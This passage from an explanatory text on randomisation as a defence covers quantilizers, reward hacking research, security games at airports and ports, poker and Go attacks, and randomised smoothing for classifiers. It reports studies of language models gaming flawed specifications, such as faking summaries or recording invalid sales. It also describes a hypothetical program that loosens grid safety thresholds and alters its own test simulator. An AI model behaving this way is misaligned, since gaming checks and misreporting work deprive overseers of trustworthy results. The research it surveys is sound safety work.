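In practice, the designer usually has a model trained to imitate the trusted base distribution, rather than the distribution itself as assumed so far. The model is least reliable for rare actions. If its probability for some set of actions is off by up to one percentage point, a disaster with a true base probability of 0.1 per cent could have a probability of 1.1 per cent in the model and 11 per cent after quantilizing with q = 0.1. The model's error accounts for ten of those eleven percentage points.

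*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines this problem for KL penalties. It considers a *Bayesian imitator*, which averages the predictions of several hypotheses about the trusted person. Suppose that under one hypothesis, with a weight of 99 per cent, this person never takes a certain action, and under another, with a weight of 1 per cent, she takes it one time in ten. The imitator gives the action a probability of 0.1 per cent, so a policy that takes it incurs only a finite penalty, even if the person would never have done so. The paper argues that an optimiser can exploit such remote possibilities because the imitator's uncertainty leaves them with a nonzero probability.

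Its remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2022. In effect, the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. In the example, that could be zero, which would rule the action out. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. The paper proves that, with a cautious enough setting, a KL penalty towards this imitator restrains the policy at least as strongly as a penalty towards the trusted person's own policy. It summarises this as replacing "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" with "Don't do anything I might never do".

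The same change would help a quantilizer by capping its probabilities at 1/q times the pessimistic values. But pessimism may leave too little to choose from. The paper acknowledges that there may be no policy close to such an imitator, and that the system may need human help indefinitely.

### Early tests of quantilizers

The first experiments, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), placed an agent in a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard method that maximises the observed reward, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A softmax version, which favours high rewards without always choosing the highest, had a slightly higher true reward. The quantilizing agent observed about as much reward as Q-learning,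 but its true reward was much higher and varied much more.

Suppose an agent picks at random among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles, then stays there. Its average true reward is 0.45 with one goal tile and 0.72 with four. Each run ends with either 0.9 or nothing, which explains the variation between runs. The result also depends on good tiles outnumbering bad ones near the top of the ranking.

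Carey's experiments used recorded human play in three games. His quantilizers imitated only the best-scoring demonstrations, and he compared them with a policy that imitated all demonstrations and with reinforcement learning on the proxy.

| Game | Proxy | True aim | Demonstrations | Quantilizers compared with full imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 | Somewhat worse |
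| Hopper | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise little different |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score without trapping the ball | 380 | Somewhat worse |

In all three games, reinforcement learning scored high on the proxy but low on the true objective, where the quantilizers did better. But full imitation beat the quantilizers in two of the games. The quantilizers did best in Hopper, although Pinball was the only game that met the conditions of the theorem. The tests, with five training runs per setting, show that staying near human behaviour helped, but not that selecting the best demonstrations reliably adds anything.

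The results also provide little evidence about the effect of random sampling. The best result in the study came from Hopper, where the policy imitated a selected part of the demonstrations and used the average of the predicted movements at each joint instead of sampling them.

### Recent work on reward hacking

When a system scores highly in a way its designers didn't intend, researchers call it *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods, such as best-of-n, that choose among a trained model's answers. It derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect proxy too strongly must lower true performance. It also introduces *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws the number of answers at random from a Poisson distribution and closely approximates the policy a KL penalty would produce if scores are evenly spread. A second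 method, *HedgeTune*, searches for the setting, such as the number of answers, at which true performance peaks. In the paper's experiments, hedging in this way did significantly better than standard best-of-n with little extra computation.

The random number of answers in Best-of-Poisson doesn't provide a new kind of protection. Choosing among n draws can make an answer at most n times as likely, so when n is random, the limit is the average n. The gain from hedging comes from limiting how hard the method selects for the proxy. To choose the right limit, the designer needs some information about true performance, such as human ratings of a sample of answers.

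*From Curiosity to Caution* changes the scores instead. It makes best-of-n pessimistic by adapting ideas from curiosity-driven exploration, where agents look for the unfamiliar, and works with a single reward model that needs no retraining. It notes that combining several reward models had reduced reward hacking in earlier work but not eliminated it. Better scores can be used together with a cap, since they make errors less common near the top of the ranking and the cap limits the damage from those that remain.

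In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings to measure how often language models exploit flawed instructions. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and had information that the grader checked only the format. In another, it could reach a sales quota only by recording invalid sales. All the models they tested gamed the specification in most of the settings.

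To find out whether training contributes to this, they compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 per cent. The average rise was 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, since the models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat before this training. Telling a model not to exploit particular flaws, or letting it give up on a task, reduced gaming substantially but didn't end it.

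These results support the claim that optimising a score increases exploitation of its errors. They don't test the remedy, because the comparison didn't include quantilizers or vary how far training could move a model from its base. The exploitation occurred even though language models normally choose their words at random, which is consistent with the earlier conclusion that random sampling without a cap is not enough.

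### Catastrophe under misspecified objectives

Most known cases of reward hacking are harmless. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when maximising a wrong objective would be catastrophic. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two benchmarks. The first is the best result available to a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes, like that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is the result of skilfully maximising an objective unrelated to those wishes. They assume the second is far worse, because a capable agent would rearrange the world to suit that objective.

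Their main theorem gives the least information that an objective must contain about the designer's wishes if maximising it is to be safe:

`bits ≥ (1/p) × d(v, u)`

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, v is the safety threshold, and u is the result of maximising an unrelated objective, plus a margin for its variation. The function d is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the objective has to cover about 1/p alternatives.

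With v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is easy to provide. The theorem is alarming only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer or harder to reach than in this example. Marklund and colleagues argue that they are, since describing a single future in full might take terabytes and an agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, but the paper leaves other kinds of generalisation to future work. A critic's main objection could therefore be that a system can generalise well enough from examples of what people want.

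Under the paper's conditions, random behaviour is safe because it is unlikely to carry out a harmful plan, not because it spreads the risk. In the paper's example, a program manages an electricity grid's software. Random edits would be unlikely to produce a change that the operators accept, let alone a blackout. A capable program that maximises a score based on the number of outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its code. Choosing at random among several such skilful plans would be no safer if all of them are harmful.

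The paper also proves "Goldilocks' Law", that however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some strength of KL penalty produce a better policy than the best uninformed one. The proof requires that some of the best uninformed policies are actually better than others. It shows only that a suitable combination exists, so a designer with a particular proxy still doesn't know how hard she can safely optimise it.

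*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a more practical scale. The top is the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent, and the bottom is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the top, while one that undoes most of the benefits of past human activity falls close to the bottom. The scale could help a designer decide whether a hidden cost should count as 10 or 1,000. But it measures performance by its expected value, so a 1 per cent chance of losing everything counts the same as a certain loss of 1 per cent. The same is true of the quantilizer's bound. A designer who considers the chance of losing everything much worse has to limit the probability of disaster directly, by choosing q so that the disaster's base probability divided by q stays below the limit.

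## Randomising against an opponent who watches

A hidden harm stays where it is when the designer changes her policy, but a burglar or smuggler can watch a patrol for weeks and then strike where it is weakest. An *adaptive opponent* knows the randomised policy and responds to it, but does not see the draw in advance. Police forces and coast guards face such opponents whenever they have more places to protect than patrols to send. An observer can learn from a fixed schedule which places will be unguarded on which day, but he can learn from a randomised one only how often each place is unguarded.

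### One guard and two buildings

Suppose a defender has one guard for two buildings. She loses 10 if an attack on the first building succeeds, 4 if an attack on the second succeeds, and nothing if the attacked building is guarded. If the guard always stands at the first building, the attacker goes to the second and the defender loses 4.

If she instead guards the first building with probability p and the second otherwise, an attack on the first costs her 10(1 − p) on average and an attack on the second costs 4p. The attacker picks whichever is larger, so she does best by making them equal:

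`10(1 − p) = 4p, so p = 10/14 ≈ 71%`

Her worst-case expected loss is then 2.86. The weights matter because a fair coin would leave the first building empty half the time and raise that loss to 5, which is worse than not randomising at all.

She can publish the 71 per cent probability without harm, since the attacker can expect no more than 2.86 from either building. But if he learns each day's draw, he can always attack the unguarded building, and her expected loss rises to 0.71 × 4 + 0.29 × 10 ≈ 5.7. The mixture also leaves the first building unguarded on 29 per cent of days. If losing that building would be a catastrophe, she should keep the guard there and accept the loss of 4 at the other.

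### When a building's value is uncertain

Now suppose the second building may be worth anything from 4 to 8. The old mixture leaves it unguarded 71 per cent of the time, so the worst-case expected loss is 0.714 × 8 = 5.71. To find the robust mixture, we solve 10(1 − p) = 8p, which gives p = 56 per cent and a worst-case expected loss of 4.44.

| Probability of guarding the first building | Loss if the second is worth 4 | Loss if the second is worth 8 |
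|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 71% | 2.86 | 5.71 |
| 64% | 3.56 | 5.15 |
| 56% | 4.44 | 4.44 |

If the second building is worth only 4 after all, the robust mixture loses 1.59 more than the old one, because it leaves the first building empty too often. It even does worse than always guarding the first building. A defender who finds this extra loss too large could minimise her largest regret instead. That gives the 64 per cent in the third row, which is never more than 0.71 worse than the best mixture for the true value.

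With more buildings and guards, the linear program from the clinic example finds the mixture. It needs one row for each way of placing the guards and one column for each building at its highest possible value.

### When the attacker has aims of his own

These calculations assume that the attacker gains what the defender loses, but a thief may value the buildings differently from the defender. If he gains 1 from either building, he goes where the guard is less likely to be. The defender can use this by guarding the first building 51 per cent of the time. The thief then goes to the second, which is unguarded 51 per cent of the time, so her expected loss is only 0.51 × 4 = 2.04.

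In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a mixture of actions, and a follower observes the mixture and picks his best response. Pita, Jain and colleagues give an example in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* where the leader gets 2 if both sides move at once, but 3.5 if she first commits to choosing between her two actions with a fair coin.

The extra gain depends on knowing what the attacker wants. If the thief in fact gains 1.1 from the first building, he expects 1.1 × 0.49 = 0.54 there and 0.51 at the second, so he attacks the first and the defender loses 4.9 on average instead of 2.04. The standard solution of such games leaves even less margin for error, because it assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target that is better for the defender. Here the solution is to guard the first building exactly 50 per cent of the time, with an expected loss of 2, but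 if the indifferent attacker chose the first building, the defender would lose 5 on average.

The attacker may not have watched at all. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, under a natural restriction on the game, the best mixture against an attacker who watches is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. The defender then doesn't need to know whether the attacker has watched. This holds for the two buildings, where the mixture is 50 per cent in both cases, but it can fail if the attacker can hit several targets.

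### Payoffs known only within intervals

Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, ask the defender only for a lowest and a highest value for each of the attacker's payoffs. Given her probabilities of guarding each target, the worst case follows in three steps:

1. Work out the lowest and the highest expected gain the attacker could have at each target.
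2. Find the largest of the lowest gains. The attacker can always get at least this much somewhere, so he will never choose a target whose highest gain is below it.
3. Among the remaining targets, find the one where an attack would cost the defender most.

She then chooses the probabilities that minimise this cost. The results below are for the thief, who gains about 1 from either building.

| Possible error in his gains, either way | Probability of guarding the first building | Worst-case expected loss |
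|---|---|---|
| None | Just over 50% | 2.00 |
| 10% | Just over 55% | 2.20 |
| 30% | Just over 65% | 2.60 |
| 43% or more | 71% | 2.86 |

In the last row, knowing his aims no longer helps her, and she returns to the mixture she would use against an attacker who wants to hurt her as much as possible.

For large problems, the method starts with a trial value for the worst-case loss and computes how much guarding is needed to stay within it. Each target must be guarded well enough either to keep the loss within that value or to make the attacker prefer another target. If this takes more guards than the defender has, the method raises the value; otherwise, it lowers the value. In Kiekintveld and colleagues' tests, it solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact method needed for 300. In 200 randomly generated games, the robust mixtures did only slightly worse than the ordinary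 ones when the attacker's payoffs were exactly as assumed.

The method assumes the defender's own losses are known, so it doesn't cover the building worth between 4 and 8. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) extends the approach to games with several moves, where payoffs are given as intervals. In *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) point out that when several defenders protect different targets without a common plan, a slight error about the attacker's payoffs can change the defenders' results dramatically. They construct solutions that withstand such errors.

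### Poor choices and missed shifts

A real attacker may misjudge the odds or act on impulse. *Stop the Compartmentalization* (Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe, 2014) describes several ways to allow for this, and these give different answers in the example of the thief and the two buildings.

- If he may attack any target at all, she should guard the first building 71 per cent of the time, for a loss of 2.86.
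- If he may attack any target whose expected gain is within 0.1 of the best, just over 55 per cent is enough, as with a 10 per cent error in his payoffs.
- If he is merely at least as likely to attack a better target as a worse one, he may still choose the first building half the time. Guarding it 51 per cent of the time could then cost her 3.47, and her best choice is again 71 per cent.

*Quantal response*, a model from behavioural economics, makes the probability of attacking a target proportional to e^(λ × expected gain), the same form as the maximum-entropy policy. A higher λ means a more careful attacker. With λ = 5, the defender does best by guarding the first building about 65 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 2.76. That is little better than 2.86, and the defender would have to estimate λ from records of attacks, which are rarely available for terrorism.

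The defender can make mistakes too. Suppose shifts start late or guards fall ill, so the true probability of guarding each building can be up to five percentage points below the plan. The loss under the 71 per cent plan can then reach 3.36, because each missed shift adds more to the loss at the first building. Planning for 74 per cent lowers this to 3.14. Earlier methods dealt separately with errors about payoffs, execution or the attacker's judgement. Nguyen and colleagues combine them in one problem, since a police force is likely to face all of them at once.

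### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Since August 2007, a program called ARMOR has helped the police at Los Angeles International Airport decide where to put vehicle checkpoints. That November it also began assigning dog patrols to the eight terminals. It assigns a probability to each of several types of attacker, such as terrorists and petty criminals. The police enter the passenger and traffic volumes, the program computes a mixture, and a random draw from it produces the schedule. In the largest game, the police had 784 ways to place their dogs.

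Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, some of whom had built ARMOR, sort the evidence on the system by kind in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (2010).

| Kind of evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule score higher than six teams sent to terminals with equal probability | Uses the same payoffs that produced the schedule |
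| Laboratory | Paid volunteers planned attacks in a game about pirates. ARMOR's mixtures beat equal probabilities in every condition | Volunteers may not act like real attackers |
| Field records | Seven checkpoint stops in January 2009 found firearms and led to five arrests | No comparison with other schedules |
| Expert opinion | Police chiefs and visiting Israeli specialists judged the system valuable | No measured outcome |

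The calculations favour ARMOR almost by design, since it picks the mixture that scores highest in its own model. Equal probabilities are also a weak standard for comparison, as the example of the fair coin and the two buildings showed. The laboratory result is stronger evidence because the volunteers were free to depart from the model, and did so whether they had no view of the defender's strategy, a partial view or a perfect one.

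The effect of randomising can't be isolated in the field records, because the police made other changes at the same time. Before ARMOR, they ran one checkpoint a day, kept it in place all day and went through the roads in a fixed, repeating order. Afterwards, a bigger budget paid for several checkpoints a day, and the police moved them between shifts. With more checkpoints, the police would find more guns even on a fixed schedule. Arrests also don't measure deterrence, because nobody can count the attacks that did not happen. Switching the system on and off to compare days would be a cleaner test, but Taylor and colleagues call it impractical at best and unethical at worst.

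The police can override the schedule, and need to when they have specific intelligence. Pita and colleagues warn that frequent overrides undo the guarantee. They describe a mixture that puts two checkpoints on roads A and B with probability 70 per cent, on A and C with 15 per cent, and on B and C with 15 per cent. If an officer forbids checkpoints on C, they will always be on A and B, and anyone who notices can drive in through C. The program warns the officer in clear cases but does not stop her. According to Taylor and colleagues, users had so far left the schedules unchanged.

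### Coast Guard patrols in Boston

The U.S. Coast Guard has used a similar program, PROTECT, to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. Defense Media Network reports that the planners divided the port into nine patrol areas and generated a randomised 60-day schedule. ARMOR assumes a perfectly rational attacker, but the paper *PROTECT* describes using quantal response instead. In its developers' simulations, this was more robust to errors than assuming full rationality.

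The U.S. Coast Guard reports that the test in Boston removed the patterns in the old patrols and sent more boats to the most valuable sites. This field result measures the patrol schedule, not attackers' behaviour. It confirms that crews carried out something close to the intended mixture, which matters because people are bad at being random unaided. A team playing attackers also compared patrols from before and after the change, which is closer to an expert rating than to a trial.

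By June 2016 the Coast Guard was using the program in New York, Los Angeles and Houston as well, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016). A version for finding illegal fishing in the Gulf of Mexico had no weather data, so it could send patrols out in storms that kept the fishing boats in port.

### Fare inspection on the Los Angeles Metro

Fare evasion is a better test than terrorism because it happens every day, so inspectors can count it. At the time of the work, passengers on the Los Angeles Metro could board without passing a locked gate, and patrols checked their tickets and fined those who had none. In *TRUSTS*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2012) computed randomised patrols, assuming that every passenger weighs the price of a ticket against the chance of a fine. They simplified the patrols so that officers could follow them.

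Their published results come from simulations with real ridership data. The county sheriff's department was running trials at the time, but Schlosser (2012) reported that September in *Transit Implements Control Tactics to Combat Fare Evasion* that the Metro was about to lock its subway gates for good. A fall in evasion after that could be due to the gates rather than the patrols.

Some experimental evidence supports unpredictable inspections. Passengers of a public transport service played a game in which they repeatedly decided whether to buy a ticket. Random inspections worked better than the same effort concentrated in crackdowns. Long crackdowns reduced cheating while they lasted, but it surged as soon as they ended. The result is only suggestive for real travel because the passengers were playing a game, but the experiment allows a direct comparison of inspection schedules, which the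 airport and port records do not.

### Anti-poaching patrols

Rangers in large parks also have far more ground than they can patrol. PAWS, a program for planning their routes, uses past patrol records to predict where poachers are likely to set snares. It estimates how uncertain each prediction is and uses these estimates to make the suggested routes more robust. Its developers ran large field tests in Murchison Falls in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia.

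Those field tests mainly measured whether the program predicts poaching correctly. They don't show whether drawing the routes at random deters poachers. Deterrence is hard to judge from patrol records because rangers find snares only where they look, and miss many even there. If rangers find more snares under a new schedule, they may be searching better places, or there may be more poaching. In some records, places without a recorded snare outnumber those with one by up to 200 to 1.

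Patrolling seems to help. In protected forests in Vietnam, the number of snares fell during the first six years of regular patrols, then stayed level despite continued effort, and remained fairly high in remote areas. Poachers may have adapted by moving to where rangers rarely go, or remote areas may simply be harder to clear, so this pattern doesn't show whether a different mixture of routes would work better.

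### Bluffing and exploitability

Card games make it easier to measure how much a player loses by being predictable. In a very small version of poker, Ann and Bob each put 1 in the pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and Bob doesn't see it. She can show it at once or bet 1 more. If she bets, Bob can give up the pot or pay 1 to see the card.

Ann should always bet with a winning card. If she never bets with a losing one, Bob gives up whenever she bets, and she breaks even on average. If she always bets, Bob always pays, and she again breaks even on average. Her best policy is to bluff with a losing card one time in three, at random, which earns her an average of 1/3 per hand whatever Bob does.

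*Exploitability* is how much worse a strategy does against its most damaging opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. Here, the exploitability of Ann's strategy is 1/3 minus her result against Bob's best reply.

| Share of losing cards on which Ann bets | Bob's best reply to a bet | Ann's average result | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Give up | 0 | 0.33 |
| 20% | Give up | 0.20 | 0.13 |
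| 33% | Either | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50% | Pay | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| All | Pay | 0 | 0.33 |

In the two-building example, if the attacker gains what the defender loses, always guarding the first building has an exploitability of 4 − 2.86 = 1.14.

In real poker, a player has to mix her actions in a vast number of situations. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* computes such mixtures by having a program play against itself. At each decision point, the program keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the mixture it used, and it chooses actions with high totals more often. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium, much as the average mixture did when exponential weights solved the clinic's table. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that programs based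 on this method have beaten professional players.

In very large games, nobody can compute the most damaging opponent exactly. Researchers can instead train an opponent against a frozen copy of the program. How well this opponent does gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability, because a better opponent might do more damage.

### Go programs and trained attackers

In Go, unlike poker, both players see the whole board, so perfect play doesn't require randomness. But the strongest programs don't play perfectly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained against KataGo, the strongest open-source program. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that amateurs easily learn to see. It still won when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move,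 and one of the researchers learned to win the same way without a computer.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program. In the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to the program's training. In the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which the program and an attacker took turns training against each other. In the third, they replaced the program's type of neural network with a *vision transformer*, in case the old type caused the weakness.

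| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Known attacks in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, first new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

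The first attack in the table took only 6 per cent of the computation used to train the program, and the third took less than 5 per cent. Deeper search helped in some cases. For example, the third attacker won only 4 per cent of games when the program searched 4,096 positions. The defended programs rarely lost to the attacks they had trained on, but they failed against an opponent who could adapt.

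None of the defences made the program's play more random, so these results don't show how much randomising would have helped. They do suggest that choosing a version of the program at random before each game would have offered little protection, because the last attacker in the nine-round series could also beat every earlier version.

Mixing would help more if the programs had different weaknesses. Suppose each of two programs loses 90 per cent of games to an attack designed for it and 5 per cent to an attack designed for the other. If a coin toss determines which one plays, an attacker who must commit to one attack wins 47.5 per cent of games. But a game of Go lasts for hundreds of moves, and the opening may reveal which program is playing. An attacker who can recognise the program and switch attacks wins 90 per cent of games, the same as if he had seen the coin toss.

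The original attacker won only 2.5 per cent of games against the vision transformer before further training. That figure comes from a search of 512 positions per move, so it isn't directly comparable with the 78 per cent in the table. But further training produced another attack of the same kind, which suggests that using a different network adds less variety than it seems to.

Tseng and colleagues propose methods that look for weaknesses during training. One, PSRO, keeps a population of strategies, finds the best mixture of them and trains a new strategy against that mixture, much as column generation adds one action at a time. Another, DeepNash, approximates an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces where mixing matters as it does in poker. Tseng and colleagues also suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. They did not test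 any of these proposals on Go.

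## Randomness in classifiers and language models

Attackers can fool an image classifier by making changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice. Like the attackers in Go, they can study the program for as long as they like before acting. Engineers have used randomness to defend classifiers, either by adding noise to the picture or by choosing among several classifiers at random. Language models already choose their words at random, mostly for variety, and this affects how often they produce harmful answers and whether many copies do so together.

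### Certifying an answer by adding noise

*Randomised smoothing* turns an existing classifier into one whose answer provably stays the same under small changes to the picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give the procedure:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, drawn afresh for each copy.
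2. Run the existing classifier on every copy and count the answers.
3. Return the most common answer, or abstain if the counts are too close to call.
4. From the counts, compute a lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer. If p is above one half, certify the radius

`R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)`

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90 per cent, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64, so no change shorter than 0.64 can alter the most common answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift each of 1,000 pixels by about 3 per cent of the range.

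The proof is a worst-case argument. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" for at least 90 per cent of the noisy copies. The uncertainty set then contains every classifier with that property, however strangely it behaves elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst of them divides the pictures by a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Under this classifier, a change of length d lowers the probability of "cat" to

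`Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )`

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below z. At d = 0.3 the probability is still 75 per cent, and it reaches one half at d = 0.64. Nobody can certify a larger radius from p and σ alone, because the worst classifier is a possible one.

The lower limit on p depends on the number of copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrong certificate. Even if all the copies get the same answer, the radius can't exceed 3.8σ with 100,000 copies or 1.5σ with 100.

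The certificate covers the answer's stability, not its correctness, so *certified accuracy* counts only pictures that the classifier gets right and certifies to at least the stated radius. These are the 2019 results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
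| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

(The third row probably contains a slip. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 1.9, so the 19 per cent is more likely to come from σ = 1.)

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, which lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The designer also has to train the classifier on noisy pictures, because they look very different from ordinary photographs.

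### Results since 2019

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists smoothing as one of the two leading methods for certifying classifiers against input changes of limited length. The other uses networks whose output can't change faster than a known rate.

Later work has improved the training. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) compares methods on handwritten digits. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.75, the 2019 method has a certified accuracy of 69 per cent, and a later method, SmoothMix, has 97 per cent. Both drop to zero at a radius of 1, as expected, since the 3.8σ limit is 0.95.

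Computing time is the main practical obstacle. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures by the 2019 procedure takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Answering without a certificate is much faster. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per picture with 100 copies, although the classifier then abstained 12 per cent of the time.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification that is nearly ten times faster. Its table of earlier methods also shows how much the noisy training matters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, one kind of smoothing certified 10 per cent of pictures without noisy training, which is no better than guessing, and 70 per cent with it. (These figures are for a radius of 0.5, measured as the sum of the absolute changes.)

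Smoothing also works with classifiers built on language models. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied it to a system that detects intrusions in network traffic. In every test, the measured robustness was higher than the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. A cautious lower limit should fall below the measured value, but the paper treats the comparison only as a consistency check because the two figures use different denominators and cover different kinds of change.

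### Whether the noise has to be random

For a given picture, the most common answer over all possible noise is fixed, and the copies with random noise only estimate it. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a designer can draw the noise once, store it and take a majority vote over the same noise for every picture. This makes the classifier deterministic, and it performs about as well as the randomised version. It suits critical decisions better because the same input always gets the same label.

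The protection therefore comes from the vote. A classifier that answers from one noisy copy has no vote, and its answer is random. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) studies such classifiers by their *adversarial risk*, the expected share of errors when an attacker knows the classifier and can change every picture within a set limit, but does not see the random draw. It proves that in problems with two classes, every random classifier has a deterministic counterpart whose adversarial risk is at least as low.

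The reason is similar to the one for sa-rectangular sets, where one model was the worst for every action. Suppose a random classifier answers "cat" with probability s, which depends on the picture. A deterministic rule could answer "cat" whenever s exceeds a threshold t. If the picture shows a cat, the attacker does best by lowering s as much as possible, whether he faces the random classifier or a rule with any threshold. The random classifier's risk therefore equals the average risk of the rules with thresholds from 0 to 1, and at least one of those rules must have a risk no higher than that average.

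### Choosing a classifier at random

The other approach keeps several classifiers and picks one at random for each picture. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) gave a game-theoretic argument for it in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They assume that the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing pictures, so he leaves a picture alone when changing it gains him nothing. They then prove that no pair of a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attack is stable, because once the attacker uses his best attack on a classifier, the designer would do better with a different one.

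To get around this, they mix a classifier with a second one that is the best response to the worst attack on the first. The attacker can now target more pictures, but many of the attacks succeed only part of the time. In their small example, the attacker can fool an ordinary classifier on 8 points. *Adversarial training*, which adds attacked pictures to the training data, lowers this to 7. With an even mixture, 2 of the 8 old attacks always work, the other 6 work half the time, and 3 new attacks also work half the time, so the attacker succeeds on an average of 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 points.

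*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows that the game always has approximate equilibria when the attacker can randomise as well. The equality in the minimax theorem therefore holds here too.

Pinot and colleagues' result is compatible with the result about thresholds. One difference is that it includes a penalty on the attacker, which the threshold argument leaves out. The more practical difference is that the designer may be unable to build the deterministic classifier that matches a randomised one. In a two-class example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the designer can use only straight-line boundaries. The best single line has an adversarial risk of 1/3, and an even mixture of two lines has a risk of 1/4. A deterministic rule can also achieve 1/4, but its boundary isn't a straight line.

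With three or more classes, randomising can help even if the designer can build any classifier. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) construct cases where it significantly lowers the best achievable risk. Suppose there are three equally likely pictures, of a cat, a dog and a fox, and each pair shares one blurred version that the attacker can substitute for either picture. A deterministic classifier has to give each blur a single label. The cat is safe only if both of its blurs are labelled "cat", but then the dog and the fox can each be attacked with the blur they share with the cat. At most one picture is safe, so the risk is at least 2/3. If the classifier instead tosses a fair coin to label each blur as one of its two animals, every attack works half the time and the risk is 1/2.

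### When a mixture of classifiers fails

Pinot and colleagues tested their mixture on CIFAR-10 and reported 55 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 42 per cent for adversarial training alone. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the usual tests overstated the robustness of such mixtures, and that the mixtures were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network.

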